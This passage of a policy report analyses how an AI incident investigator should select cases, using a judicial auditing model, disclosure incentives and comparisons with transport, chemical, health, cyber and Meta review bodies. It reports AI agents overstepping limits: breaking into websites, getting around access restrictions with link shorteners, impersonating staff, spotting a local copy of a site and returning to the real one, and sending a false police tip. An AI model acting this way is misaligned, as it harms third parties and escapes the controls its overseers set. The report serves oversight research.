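The contrast between admitting and excluding evidence fits the model, but it would also appear if a conservative Court wanted to overturn liberal results regardless of who had reached them. The fall from 50% to 18% is a better test, because it suggests that the Court believed conservative judges when they threw out evidence from a search that looked bad. The estimate of that fall is imprecise and is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Cameron and colleagues also note that their measure of judges' leanings is crude and that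 they studied one area of law under one Chief Justice.

Later work reaches similar conclusions. *Consider the Source (and the Message)* argues that justices consider both who sat on the lower-court panel and what it decided. Lindquist, Haire and Songer, in *Supreme Court Auditing of the US Courts of Appeals*, found that the Court chooses which regional courts to check based partly on its recent dealings with each court and how often that court's judges dissent. A regulator could similarly record how often each developer's earlier reports turned out to be incomplete. However, Lax (2003), in *Certiorari and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy*, shows that freedom to choose its cases gives the Supreme Court only limited power to make lower courts comply.

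### An admission and a denial of fault

Nobody has tested strategic auditing on AI developers, but the reasoning about leanings applies to them fairly well. A developer would normally rather clear itself than admit fault, so an admission goes against its leaning.

Suppose two developers each report an incident, and the body starts by thinking that each has a 50% chance of being at fault. Developers at fault admit it 40% of the time and otherwise clear themselves. Developers not at fault blame themselves by mistake only 2% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that each developer was at fault is now:

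after an admission: (0.5 × 0.40) ÷ (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 95%

after it clears itself: (0.5 × 0.60) ÷ (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 38%

One developer's admission nearly settles who was at fault in its incident. The other developer's denial has lowered the estimated probability that it was at fault only from 50% to 38%, so a body that can check just one of the two accounts should check the denial. But if the body wants to learn why the failure happened, the admitted incident may still be the better one to investigate, because a cooperative developer is more likely to hand over its logs.

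A lower court in the model can only admit or exclude the evidence, but a developer can choose how much to disclose about what went wrong. In its July account of its break-ins, for example, Anthropic admitted operational failures but not the more troubling biased reasoning, which it acknowledged in September. An investigator should therefore treat an admission as a minimum and ask what else went wrong.

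Some companies may also gain from admitting fault, because they sell themselves on safety or want to publish their own version first, and their admissions are then weaker evidence. Outsiders can put more trust in conduct that would be risky for a developer with something to hide. According to Redwood Research, one of the two organisations involved, OpenAI gave the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. This makes it much less likely that the company misdescribed what its agents did, but it is not evidence about OpenAI's safeguards, which the investigation did not cover.

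Investigators have biases too. The UK AI Security Institute would have looked better if it had blamed only the models for what happened in its July test. Its report also listed weaknesses in the Institute's test setup, which gives readers more reason to believe the report.

### When a developer will disclose

In the model, the Supreme Court does not review a lower court's decision when that court has ruled against its own leaning. An AI investigator may instead target developers that act against their own interest, because it learns about incidents largely from developers' disclosures. If it investigates the incidents they disclose, developers will be most likely to face an investigation when they admit fault.

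A developer that has a choice, and weighs only its own interests, will disclose an incident if:

expected benefit > (chance of investigation if it discloses − chance if it stays silent) × cost of an investigation

A developer that discloses an incident may get credit for honesty, help with the repair and a chance to correct rumours. The cost of an investigation includes lawyers, staff time, bad publicity and any penalty. Suppose this cost is €10 million, and the chance of an investigation is 60% if the developer discloses and 10% if it stays silent. Disclosure then raises the chance by 50 percentage points and the expected cost by €5 million, so the developer gains from disclosing only if the benefits are worth more than that.

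The formula assumes that an investigation costs the developer the same whether it discloses the incident or stays silent. If the costs differ, the developer compares the expected cost after disclosure with the expected cost after silence.

| Change from the starting case | Expected cost if it discloses | Expected cost if silent | Benefit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €6m | €1m | More than €5m |
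| Outsiders discover more, so silence carries a 40% chance of investigation | €6m | €4m | More than €2m |
| The law halves the cost for developers that disclose | €3m | €1m | More than €2m |
| Silence carries a 40% chance, and concealment doubles the cost | €6m | €8m | None |

The figures are invented, but they show that a regulator can encourage disclosure without being lenient. In the last row, the developer discloses even if it gets nothing in return, because staying silent would cost it €2 million more than disclosing.

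### The risk of staying silent

Developers cannot count on keeping an incident secret. Outside researchers found undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites, a US data site and the University of New Mexico (Nolan, 2026, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*). Google disclosed its Gemini model's break-ins only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment (Fischer and Presta).

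Secrecy was even less likely in an episode from October. Trajectory Labs, a small company that tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to stop. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) recounts that the agents searched for hidden pages, tried to break into a database and impersonated Epoch staff by name. When Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, they worked out that it was a copy and twice returned to the real one.

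Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* states that the agents reached no private data. Epoch and Trajectory each published an account on the same day, although no regulator required them to. Trajectory described its own failures, including a gap in supervision when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch proposed that testers get site owners' consent beforehand, monitor tests as they run and report fully afterwards.

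Neely thinks each organisation was candid because it knew the other would publish. Silence would then have brought almost as much scrutiny as disclosure, so in the inequality each had little more to lose by disclosing. Neely is only inferring their motives, and concedes that two reports are thin evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect. The explanation also would not apply where no outsider knows of the incident.

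### What followed the disclosures of 2026

Anthropic gave regulators and the public a good deal to react to. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
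- using link-shortening services to get around limits on the model's web access.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic had notified each agency involved and briefed the White House. It judged the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins it had reported on 30 July and 9 September. It did not name the affected organisations, partly at their request, so outsiders cannot easily check that judgement.

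The false tip to the Philadelphia police became public on the same day. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the tip on 18 July while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, but for most of that time Anthropic had not detected the tip. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer found an incident late or hid it.

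After Anthropic's disclosures, the White House task force demanded immediate notification from every developer, so Anthropic's candour also put new pressure on its competitors. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent its subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and that the agency planned to make executives testify.

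*AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the FTC's investigation on 30 September, nine days before Anthropic published, so the dates do not support the conclusion that the October disclosures brought on the subpoenas. The July and September disclosures may have contributed. The companies' silence about other incidents may have contributed too, since Walker describes scrutiny of those incidents as part of the background to the investigation.

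The European case fits the inequality more closely, because the AI Office's requests for information and the European Commission's plans for formal investigations came after Anthropic and OpenAI had volunteered reports. But the Hugging Face breach had been public since July, so the Commission could have asked about it without a report from OpenAI. The two companies had also had some of the year's most serious known incidents, which would be reason enough to investigate them first.

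There is no good evidence that the inquiries have made developers disclose less. Anthropic published its October report after news of the FTC's investigation had broken. Two weeks before that news, OpenAI had announced a voluntary system for disclosing misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. But published reports cannot show whether developers are disclosing less, because outsiders do not see what companies withhold.

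Fixed disclosure rules would help. Anthropic said in September that it was setting clear criteria for what it would report and when. If a company publishes such criteria and an auditor can check that it follows them, outsiders can take its silence as a sign that no incident met the criteria. Without such criteria, a company that monitors its models closely and publishes 30 incidents may look worse than one that monitors them poorly and finds 3.

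### Protecting developers that report

A safe harbour is a legal promise that someone who meets certain conditions will not face a particular penalty. GovAI recommends that regulators pilot safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports. The protection for incident reports in Representative Moran's bill is an example of a safe harbour.

In the inequality, a safe harbour reduces the harm to a developer from disclosure, but perhaps not by much. Fischer and Presta write that when AI agents break out and hack someone, the companies are mostly not responsible under current law. If so, much of what a developer fears is publicity and lost business, which no regulator can prevent. A promise from one authority also does not bind the others, so an American safe harbour would not stop the European Commission from using a report that the developer had published.

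Another reply is to have one organisation learn from incidents and another assign blame. Accident investigators have the longest experience of this separation, including rules on which evidence stays confidential. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave a large body of raw evidence to two non-profits that could not punish it, while the AI Office, which can ask for fines, judged the company's report insufficient. This is only one incident, and OpenAI chose the non-profits and limited what they could examine. Its control over the investigation might therefore explain the difference as much as the non-profits' inability to punish it.

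Separation also works only if developers believe in it, and regulators and plaintiffs can read published investigations. Hoefer points out that courts could use such records to distinguish foreseeable failures from new ones. That would help the public but worry a developer deciding how much to write down.

A body could also choose some cases at random. If everyone knows this, people have no reason to read suspicion of the developer into the choice of one of these incidents, or approval into the decision to pass over another. This should reduce the bad publicity of being chosen. Random checks also mean that developers can't count on the body to ignore any particular type of incident, whereas the court in the model predictably ignores searches above 0.69.

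Drawing incidents by lot from the pool reduces the penalty for disclosure but does not remove it, because concealed incidents are not in the pool. If the body investigates one known incident in ten, disclosing an incident raises its chance of selection from zero to 10%. To reach concealed incidents, the body would have to draw developers or periods of activity at random and search the logs, which few bodies have the legal power to do.

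### The argument for enforcement

All these protections have drawbacks, and some people would say that serious harm should be punished no matter who reports it. Families, customers and hacked companies have claims too, and a developer should not be able to escape them by confessing to an agency. Governments are already acting on this view. Curi reports that on the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

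Leniency can also weaken prevention. Suppose an incident has a 50% chance of happening and carries a €10 million penalty, and a developer can prevent it with a €3 million safeguard. The expected penalty is €5 million, so the developer buys the safeguard. If a safe harbour halves the penalty for any developer that reports, the expected penalty falls to €2.5 million, and it becomes cheaper to skip the safeguard and report the incident if it happens.

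Developers could also exploit a safe harbour by waiting to report an incident until it was about to be discovered. Google's disclosure came after a journalist's question. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach, and then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared early findings instead of waiting to finish its own investigation. A safe harbour with a short deadline, counted from when the company learned of the incident, would have excluded both companies.

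A law can protect the report without excusing the harm, so the two sides are less opposed than they seem. Prosecutors could still bring a case with evidence they had gathered themselves, and injured people could still sue. The law could also reserve its heaviest penalties for concealment and false reports.

The auditing model gives a reason to do so. Suppose a developer at fault would lose €1 million by admitting it. If the body catches the developer in a false denial, the developer loses that €1 million plus a penalty. With a penalty of €500,000, the body has to check two thirds of denials to make lying unprofitable. With a penalty of €4 million, it has to check only one in five, and with no penalty it has to check them all. An investigator that can look into only a few incidents a year therefore depends on another authority to punish developers that mislead it.

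## How accident investigators and review boards select

Accident investigators and review boards have chosen cases for decades, under quite different rules. The five bodies compared here range from one that must investigate every accident of a certain kind to one that takes a few dozen cases a year out of hundreds of thousands. Three of them now also examine AI systems, but nobody wrote their rules with AI in mind.

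| Body | Must it take cases? | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| National Transportation Safety Board (US) | Yes in civil aviation, mostly not on the roads | Congress for aviation, the agency for road crashes |
| Chemical Safety Board (US) | Yes on paper, no in practice | Its chairperson |
| Health Services Safety Investigations Body (England) | Only if a minister directs it | The body itself, under published criteria |
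| Cyber Safety Review Board (US, dissolved 2025) | After the gravest incidents, though it did not always do so | The Secretary of Homeland Security or the president |
| Oversight Board (Meta) | No | A committee of its members |

### Transport accidents

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a federal agency that establishes the probable cause of transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent them. Federal law requires it to investigate every civil aircraft accident, so it cannot choose its aviation cases. There are well over a thousand of these accidents a year, most of them in small private planes.

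The same law lets the agency decide how detailed each investigation should be and have others do part of the work. An airliner crash gets a large team for a year or more, while a light aircraft that runs off a grass strip may get a report of a few pages, based on facts that the Federal Aviation Administration collected. The agency therefore chooses how deeply to investigate each accident, but not whether to investigate it.

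The short reports are useful because they give every accident in the pool a basic record and a stated cause, so anyone can count how often a cause occurs without relying on a few selected accidents. They also record unusual faults that did little harm.

The NTSB has discretion over which highway accidents it investigates. A presentation by the agency (NTSB, 2023) quotes the rule that makes it responsible for "selected" highway accidents, which it investigates with state or local authorities. The law lets it investigate an accident outside its fixed duties if the accident was catastrophic, if it involved a recurring problem, or if investigating it would serve the agency's general purposes, which could cover almost anything.

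The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has only 30 people to investigate highway crashes, according to Automotive Fleet, so it ranks crashes by four questions. Two of these are whether public interest is high and the agency could help restore confidence, and whether the crash might reveal new safety issues. Rob Molloy, who ran the agency's highway work, told Heavy Duty Trucking that it usually investigates crashes big enough to attract national interest. It may also choose a crash because it has not investigated that kind for a while, or because the crash would show the benefit of a measure on its "most wanted list" of safety improvements.

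That last reason makes sense for an agency that can only persuade, but it means the agency chooses cases for the conclusion it expects to reach. Suppose automatic braking would have prevented 20% of serious truck crashes. If the agency picks six crashes to support the argument for automatic braking and four more at random, it will find that braking would have prevented about seven of the ten. Readers couldn't use that figure to estimate what share of serious truck crashes braking would prevent.

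The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how the NTSB had compiled its most wanted list for 2019 and 2020. It thought the method was well designed, but found that the NTSB had not fully documented how staff applied their own criteria, or explained why the issues they picked were ready for action. The review covered the choice of issues, not crashes, but where staff pick crashes to illustrate the list, the same undocumented judgements also affect which crashes the NTSB investigates.

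### Chemical accidents

Congress modelled the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) on the NTSB, but the CSB is small, with a budget of around $14 million and fewer than 50 employees, according to Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*. The Clean Air Act directs it to investigate any accidental release that causes a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage. Read literally, that duty is almost as broad as the NTSB's in aviation. The CSB has never had the staff to investigate every such release, so it chooses among them.

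The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's strategic plan for 2022 to 2026 commits it to reviewing all reported incidents and selecting those likely to yield recommendations that protect the public. This is close to selecting for learning value. It may also steer the board away from accidents that nobody understands, because investigators can more easily foresee a useful recommendation when they have some idea of the cause.

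The chairperson decides whether to send a team. Under an older version of the CSB's *Board Order 028*, the other members could vote to recall the investigators and cancel the investigation. That vote is a check on starting the wrong case, but it doesn't help when the chairperson declines to start one. It also requires other members. A revised order from the CSB (2026) bars a sole member from taking actions that require the board's approval, with some listed exceptions.

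The members have more influence later in the process. The CSB's *Board Order 040* (2017) has the lead investigator settle the scope of each investigation in consultation with the board, which then votes on the final report. The CSB withholds its internal protocol, which contains the detailed procedures, from the public under a freedom of information exemption meant for law-enforcement techniques, although the CSB does not enforce any law.

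Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a campaign group, sued the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) twice in 2015 for documents that included its rules for screening accidents. In *New Transparency Is Opaque at Chemical Safety Board*, PEER complained that the CSB had opened no investigation for more than seven months, during which there were over 20 major accidents, and had not explained why. PEER's account is partisan, since it was fighting the CSB in court, but official auditors had similar concerns. In *FY 2015 U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Management Challenges* (2015), the EPA Office of Inspector General urged the CSB to increase its investigations and control them better. The same office had concluded in 2013 that the CSB had no effective system for meeting its goal of conducting investigations, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 114-26*.

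The CSB's *Board Orders* page now lists an order called "Incident Selection Process", issued in August 2015, between PEER's two lawsuits.

Starting more investigations can also create a backlog. In July 2021, the Union of Concerned Scientists (2021) and other groups wrote to the chairperson with a table of 19 investigations, apparently all unfinished. The latest was into an explosion at a paint factory in Columbus, Ohio, that April. With so few investigators, each new case delays the others. A body therefore has to consider how many cases it can finish as well as which to take next.

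For its first two decades, the CSB also had no reporting rule of its own and learned of accidents largely from the news and other agencies. Companies send some accident reports to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), but they have up to six months to do so, and the CSB (2024) points out that it must decide whether to send a team long before then. In 2019, a court ordered the CSB to issue a rule, and since March 2020 companies have had to report serious releases directly to it within eight hours.

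The new reports allowed the CSB to investigate incidents with less work. Bloomberg Law's *The Chemical Safety Board Quietly Expands Its Incidents Review* describes "desk investigations", in which staff work through reported incidents without visiting the site, and interprets them as a response to the complaint that the CSB investigates too little. ISHN's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board to Provide the Public with More Information* (2025) reports that the CSB began publishing summaries of reported incidents in January 2025, starting with a volume of 26. Outsiders can use these summaries to compare the incidents the CSB investigates with at least some of those reported to it, which they could not do when PEER sued.

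The Trump administration has again proposed to eliminate the agency's funding, arguing that it duplicates the work of the EPA and the workplace safety regulator, OSHA. Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official, disagrees. He told Maui News that those agencies mostly check whether a company broke existing rules, while the CSB can pursue causes that no rule covers, such as tired workers or poor maintenance. Congress has rejected earlier attempts to close the CSB. The agency was still issuing reports and updates in August and October 2026, including a final report on an explosion at a US Steel plant in Pennsylvania, published a year after the accident.

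### Patient safety in England

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates risks to patients in England's National Health Service (NHS), and in private care where there may be lessons for the NHS. It replaced the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) in October 2023.

Unlike the CSB, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) has to tell the public how it chooses incidents. Part 4 of the Health and Care Act 2022 requires it to publish its selection criteria, the principles and processes it will follow, and how long it aims to take. HSSIB grades each potential investigation as minor, moderate or major on four criteria.

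| Criterion | Minor | Major |
|---|---|---|
| Potential harm | Low risk, such as a minor reversible condition | Serious risk, such as death or permanent disability |
| Scale | Isolated, for example in a single setting | A wide range of settings across the country |
| Health inequalities | No obvious link | Strong link |
| Potential to drive improvement | An investigation would be unlikely to produce new learning | An investigation would be likely to produce new learning and help improve safety |

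The first criterion counts potential as well as actual harm, so near misses can qualify. The fourth comes closest of the rules described here to measuring learning value, because it grades the investigation rather than the problem. Under these criteria, the misdirected ambulance from the earlier example would rate as major for harm but minor for improvement, because the supplier had already found the error. A severity trigger would have selected that case automatically.

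HSSIB does not combine the grades into a score, so it still has to decide whether a rare fault that kills should come before a common one that injures, and reasonable people could disagree. Outsiders can use the criteria to argue about HSSIB's choices, but not to predict which cases it will investigate. The Secretary of State can also direct HSSIB to investigate a concern, so ministers can add a case that would have ranked low on the criteria.

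HSSIB has begun investigating ambient voice technology in hospitals, which is AI software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. Taylor (2026), in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations*, quotes HSSIB's interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, who called this an area where AI is "accelerating" but people do not fully understand the implications for patient safety. She did not mention any particular accident, and a body that could investigate only after harm reached a set severity would have had to wait for one.

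### Major cyberattacks

In May 2021, President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which brought together federal officials and private experts under the Department of Homeland Security. His order required the Secretary of Homeland Security to convene the board after any cyber incident serious enough for the government to set up a special coordinating group. The Secretary or the president could also convene it at other times.

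The order also required the board to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in an update to widely used network software and entered the networks of several federal agencies. The board never reviewed the attack. It started instead with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free software component that programmers had built into products all over the world.

Officials explained that others had already studied SolarWinds closely, which is a reasonable argument if cases are chosen for what they can teach. ProPublica reporters argued in 2024 that the decision not to review it had done harm. The SolarWinds attackers had also exploited a weakness in a Microsoft product, and a public review might have put pressure on Microsoft to improve its security before other hackers broke into its email service in 2023. Nobody can know whether Microsoft would have acted in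 time. But the existence of other studies is a weak reason to refuse a case unless somebody has checked whether they covered the awkward questions.

The board's next two reviews covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, and the 2023 break-in at Microsoft. Its fourth review, of the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon, was under way when the new administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025, Gizmodo reported. Salt Typhoon had entered the networks of at least nine large American telecommunications companies, according to The Record's *Senators call on Trump admin to reinstate cyber review board*.

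The department said it dismissed all its advisory committees to end the misuse of resources and concentrate on national security (Security Magazine, *Trump administration dismisses Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)*, 2025). It did not object to the board's choice of cases. In May 2025, four Democratic senators asked the department to re-establish the board, calling its role in national security "vital" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025).

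The board was easy to close because it existed by executive order, whereas eliminating the CSB requires Congress to agree. A future board for AI incidents would be harder to close if it were created by statute. Besides Senator Markey's proposal of September 2026, there is now a bipartisan bill to create a board for both cyber and AI incidents. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on the bill in November, after a series of technology outages, in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*.

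### Appeals against Meta

Since 2020, the Oversight Board has reviewed Meta's decisions to remove posts from Facebook and Instagram or leave them up. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its recommendations on the company's general rules do not (Geo News, *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results*). Under its charter, the board seeks the cases with the greatest potential to guide future decisions and policies. Staff prepare a shortlist, and a committee of board members chooses from it.

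The board takes a smaller share of its pool of potential cases than any other body described here. By the end of 2021, users had submitted more than a million appeals, and the board issued 20 decisions that year, or roughly one for every 50,000 appeals. The US Supreme Court granted about one petition in 59 in its October 2024 term. The board overturned Meta in 14 of the 20 decisions, but that rate, like the Supreme Court's reversal rate, applies only to the chosen cases.

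Selecting a case can change its outcome before any hearing. When the board selects a post, Meta reviews it again and sometimes concludes that it made a mistake and reverses its decision. The board publishes these cases as short "summary decisions". An AI developer might similarly repair a fault as soon as an investigator asked about it, which is another reason to secure the faulty version before asking.

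The board also picks subjects in advance. In 2024, when many countries voted, it focused on elections and chose cases about voter fraud, misinformation and political satire (Oversight Board, *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*, 2025). A shift like this can make a problem seem to be growing when the board has only chosen more cases about it.

Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and several platforms under EU law, cannot choose its cases as the Oversight Board does. Between November 2024 and August 2025 it received nearly 10,000 disputes, according to RTÉ. More than 3,300 were within its scope; it had decided over 1,500 of those and expected to finish the rest within weeks. Unlike the Oversight Board's results, its results could show how often platforms go wrong in disputed cases within its scope. But its decisions do not bind the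 platforms, and Meta implemented only about half of those to which it responded.

The Oversight Board relies on its recommendations to extend the effect of a few dozen cases to billions of users. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). The report is Meta's own account of an institution it created, and Meta did not necessarily agree with the recommendations it responded to.

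### One event or many

Besides single events, all five bodies can investigate a theme, meaning a hazard or pattern common to many events.

The CSB has investigated both single accidents and hazards common to many accidents. Its report on the US Steel explosion examines one accident at one plant. In 2002 the CSB published its first hazard investigation, on uncontrolled chemical reactions, for which it reviewed more than 150 serious accidents, according to an archived CSB page. More than half of them involved chemicals that federal process-safety rules did not cover. An investigation of a single explosion could not have established that. This finding led the CSB to recommend changes to the regulations.

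Selection can distort the two kinds of investigation in different ways. In an event investigation, the chosen accident may be untypical. In a theme investigation, investigators gather every recorded accident relevant to a chosen theme, famous or not, so a vivid case is less likely to dominate. However, they know less about each accident and still depend on which ones were recorded.

If a theme investigation draws only on cases the body had already chosen, it repeats any bias in how they were chosen. HSIB, the earlier English body, looked for common themes in 22 of its own investigations and presented the results as the most significant threats to patient safety it had found so far. Ministers had directed it to investigate repeated harm, problems affecting more than one setting, and new kinds of harm, so the 22 were likely to point to systemic problems. The analysis may well be right about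 what went wrong in those cases, but it can't be used to rank dangers across the NHS, where staff record more than two million safety incidents a year.

Other bodies also examine both individual incidents and broader issues. The NTSB's highway safety office writes special reports on trends across crashes and investigates individual crashes that involve new technology, such as automated vehicles, according to the NTSB's *Office of Highway Safety* page. The Cyber Safety Review Board's report on Lapsus$ covered attacks on many companies, while its report on Microsoft covered one intrusion. The Oversight Board rules on individual posts and also gives policy advisory opinions on general questions, according to its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* page, but Meta, the company under review, proposes the questions for those opinions.

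### What investigators keep confidential

To encourage candour, governments usually limit what anyone else can do with an accident investigation.

In the United States, the law mainly restricts the use of investigators' conclusions. Litigants may not use an NTSB report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident, and a similar rule covers the CSB's findings and recommendations. The NTSB may not release cockpit voice recordings to the public, but it publishes transcripts of the relevant parts. Courts can still hear the underlying facts, so these rules do not give immunity to an airline that caused a crash.

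England goes further and protects what witnesses tell HSSIB. The UK government's *Health Services Safety Investigations Body Impact Assessment* describes a "safe space" that shields this material from disclosure and is intended to encourage a culture of learning. One exception is that the High Court can order disclosure if it decides that the interests of justice outweigh the damage to future investigations.

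This arrangement nearly changed in 2026. A review of patient safety had recommended moving HSSIB's work into the Care Quality Commission, the regulator that inspects hospitals, and the government put the proposal in its Health Bill. Patient safety managers feared a conflict between investigation and regulation. The government promised to keep the legal protections, but some managers doubted that staff would keep trusting those protections. Ministers dropped the plan in October, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026). The fact sheet for the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) now lists preserving HSSIB's current status.

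The managers were predicting how their colleagues would behave rather than reporting a measured effect. But they work with the people who would have to speak candidly, and they thought a legal promise was worth less when the organisation making it could also punish. This supports the argument for separating investigation from enforcement in AI, where developers' lawyers will read the terms of such a promise more closely than a nurse would.

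An investigative body can keep evidence confidential and still disclose how it selects cases. HSSIB, for example, protects its witnesses and publishes its selection criteria. When PEER sued the CSB, the public could read the CSB's findings in full but could not find out why it had chosen those accidents.

### Whether the selection rule changed what they learned

To isolate the effect of a selection rule, a researcher would need to compare the lessons from two sets of investigations chosen from the same pool of accidents under different rules. None of the evidence here provides that comparison. The NTSB comes closest because it must investigate aviation accidents but can choose which road accidents to investigate. However, airlines and truck drivers differ in too many other ways to attribute differences in the lessons to the selection rule.

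The number of recommendations adopted is a poor measure of how well a body selects accidents. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board has made 1,035 recommendations and closed 916, or 89%, but it also closes recommendations that the recipient has refused, so the share adopted is lower. Even a true adoption rate would be hard to interpret, because a body that selects accidents likely to yield practical recommendations should see more of them adopted than one that takes on harder problems.

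Sometimes a body chooses the right incidents to investigate, but no one acts on its recommendations. The CSB linked three disasters in 2019 to a lack of equipment for shutting off chemical flows from a safe distance, and recommended new federal requirements. Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026) reports that its recommendations to the EPA and OSHA were still open more than two years later. The CSB had found a repeated cause, which suggests that it chose its incidents well enough in this case. A better selection rule would not have changed how the two regulators responded.

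An aviation case shows why a duty to investigate minor accidents can matter. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 over Ontario, and the pilots landed with no deaths. The NTSB investigated, found that the door could appear locked when it was not, and recommended changes within weeks. A body that investigated only fatal accidents would not have examined the fault. But the Federal Aviation Administration did not make the changes compulsory, and in March 1974 the same weakness brought down a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, killing all 346 people on board.

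The duty covered accidents but not near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood their clearance to land, and all 92 people on board died. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Two years later the US government opened a confidential system for pilots to report such events, and had NASA run it because NASA had no power to punish pilots.

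## Selection rules for an AI investigator

An AI oversight body could model some of its selection rules on those of accident investigators, but those rules don't settle how it should allocate a small number of investigations. The proposals made for AI so far mostly concern the related decisions of which incidents developers should report and which ones governments should handle together.

### A procedure for sorting incidents

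Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, drew up a procedure for deciding when an incident needs a response from several countries. They began with 27 possible considerations, taken from AI law and from fields such as health, finance and nuclear safety, and reduced them to eight criteria. An assessor applies these in a fixed order:

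1. Was AI a cause? If it clearly was not, the assessor discards the incident. A doubtful case stays in while someone gathers more evidence.
2. Is the system in scope? Some laws exempt military systems, but the framework proposes no exemptions.
3. Has an emergency occurred? The assessor escalates at once, even without proven harm, if a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone has taken a dangerous model's weights and nobody has confirmed containment, or if the developer cannot confirm that it can correct or shut down a system.
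4. Is the incident part of a pattern? The assessor combines incidents with a common root cause if they occur within about 30 days (for a shared technical component), 60 days (for similar uses) or 90 days (for similar behaviour in different models).
5. How severe is the harm? The assessor escalates if any category of harm reaches level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale.
6. Does stopping the harm, or responding to its spread, require several countries to work together? If so, the assessor escalates.
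7. Is some of the harm permanent, with consequences for other countries? If so, the assessor escalates.
8. Was it a near miss? The assessor issues an alert if the harm could have reached level 4 or 5 and the same failure could affect other developers or countries. Otherwise the assessor discards the incident.

Gomez and colleagues then tried the procedure on ten documented incidents.

| Incident | Result |
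|---|---|
| State-backed hackers' use of Claude for espionage | Escalate |
| Sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, some of children | Escalate |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate |
| Influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate |
| Propaganda planted online for AI models to learn from | Escalate |
| Exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
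| Agent's published attack on a software volunteer | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot in India, with no confirmed role for AI | Discard |
| Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police before a school shooting in Canada | Discard |

The researchers picked the incidents to probe difficult areas and had no agreed answers to compare with their own, so these results do not measure accuracy. The trial did expose some faults. Neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any single category, although regulators and the public treated both as severe. Gomez and colleagues call the severity test "essentially non-functional" for harm of this kind and say both cases escalated because the harm crossed borders, but elsewhere they credit the test with catching the Grok images once they had added the harms together. They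 also discarded the military case under an exemption that their second criterion does not contain.

An investigator looks for incidents that can teach something new, while an official who coordinates governments looks for those that need an international response. An incident can meet either test without meeting the other. The procedure dropped the school shooting because the chatbot had not caused it, but an investigation might teach developers a lot about when to warn the police.

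Two of the criteria would still be useful to an investigator. The investigator could use the pattern test to combine the 6,000 bookkeeping errors of €40 each from the earlier example, if somebody had collected the reports. They could use the near-miss test to check whether other systems have the same weakness, which is a large part of learning value.

### How serious is serious enough?

GovAI argues for compulsory independent investigations based on how the public learned of the incidents of 2026. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, but the news came from outside researchers, companies that AI agents had breached, government testers and developers' own statements. GovAI would extend those laws to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Developers would also have to plan fixes, and someone would check that they had made them. Also in September,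 two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI called for a new federal agency to investigate AI companies, Common Dreams reported.

GovAI's summary would require an independent investigation of "sufficiently serious" incidents and near misses, and CSET would have a board investigate "significant" ones. A body could not work out from either term how many investigators to hire. One possible definition is Gomez and colleagues' near-miss test, which requires both a potential for severe harm and a weakness that others may share.

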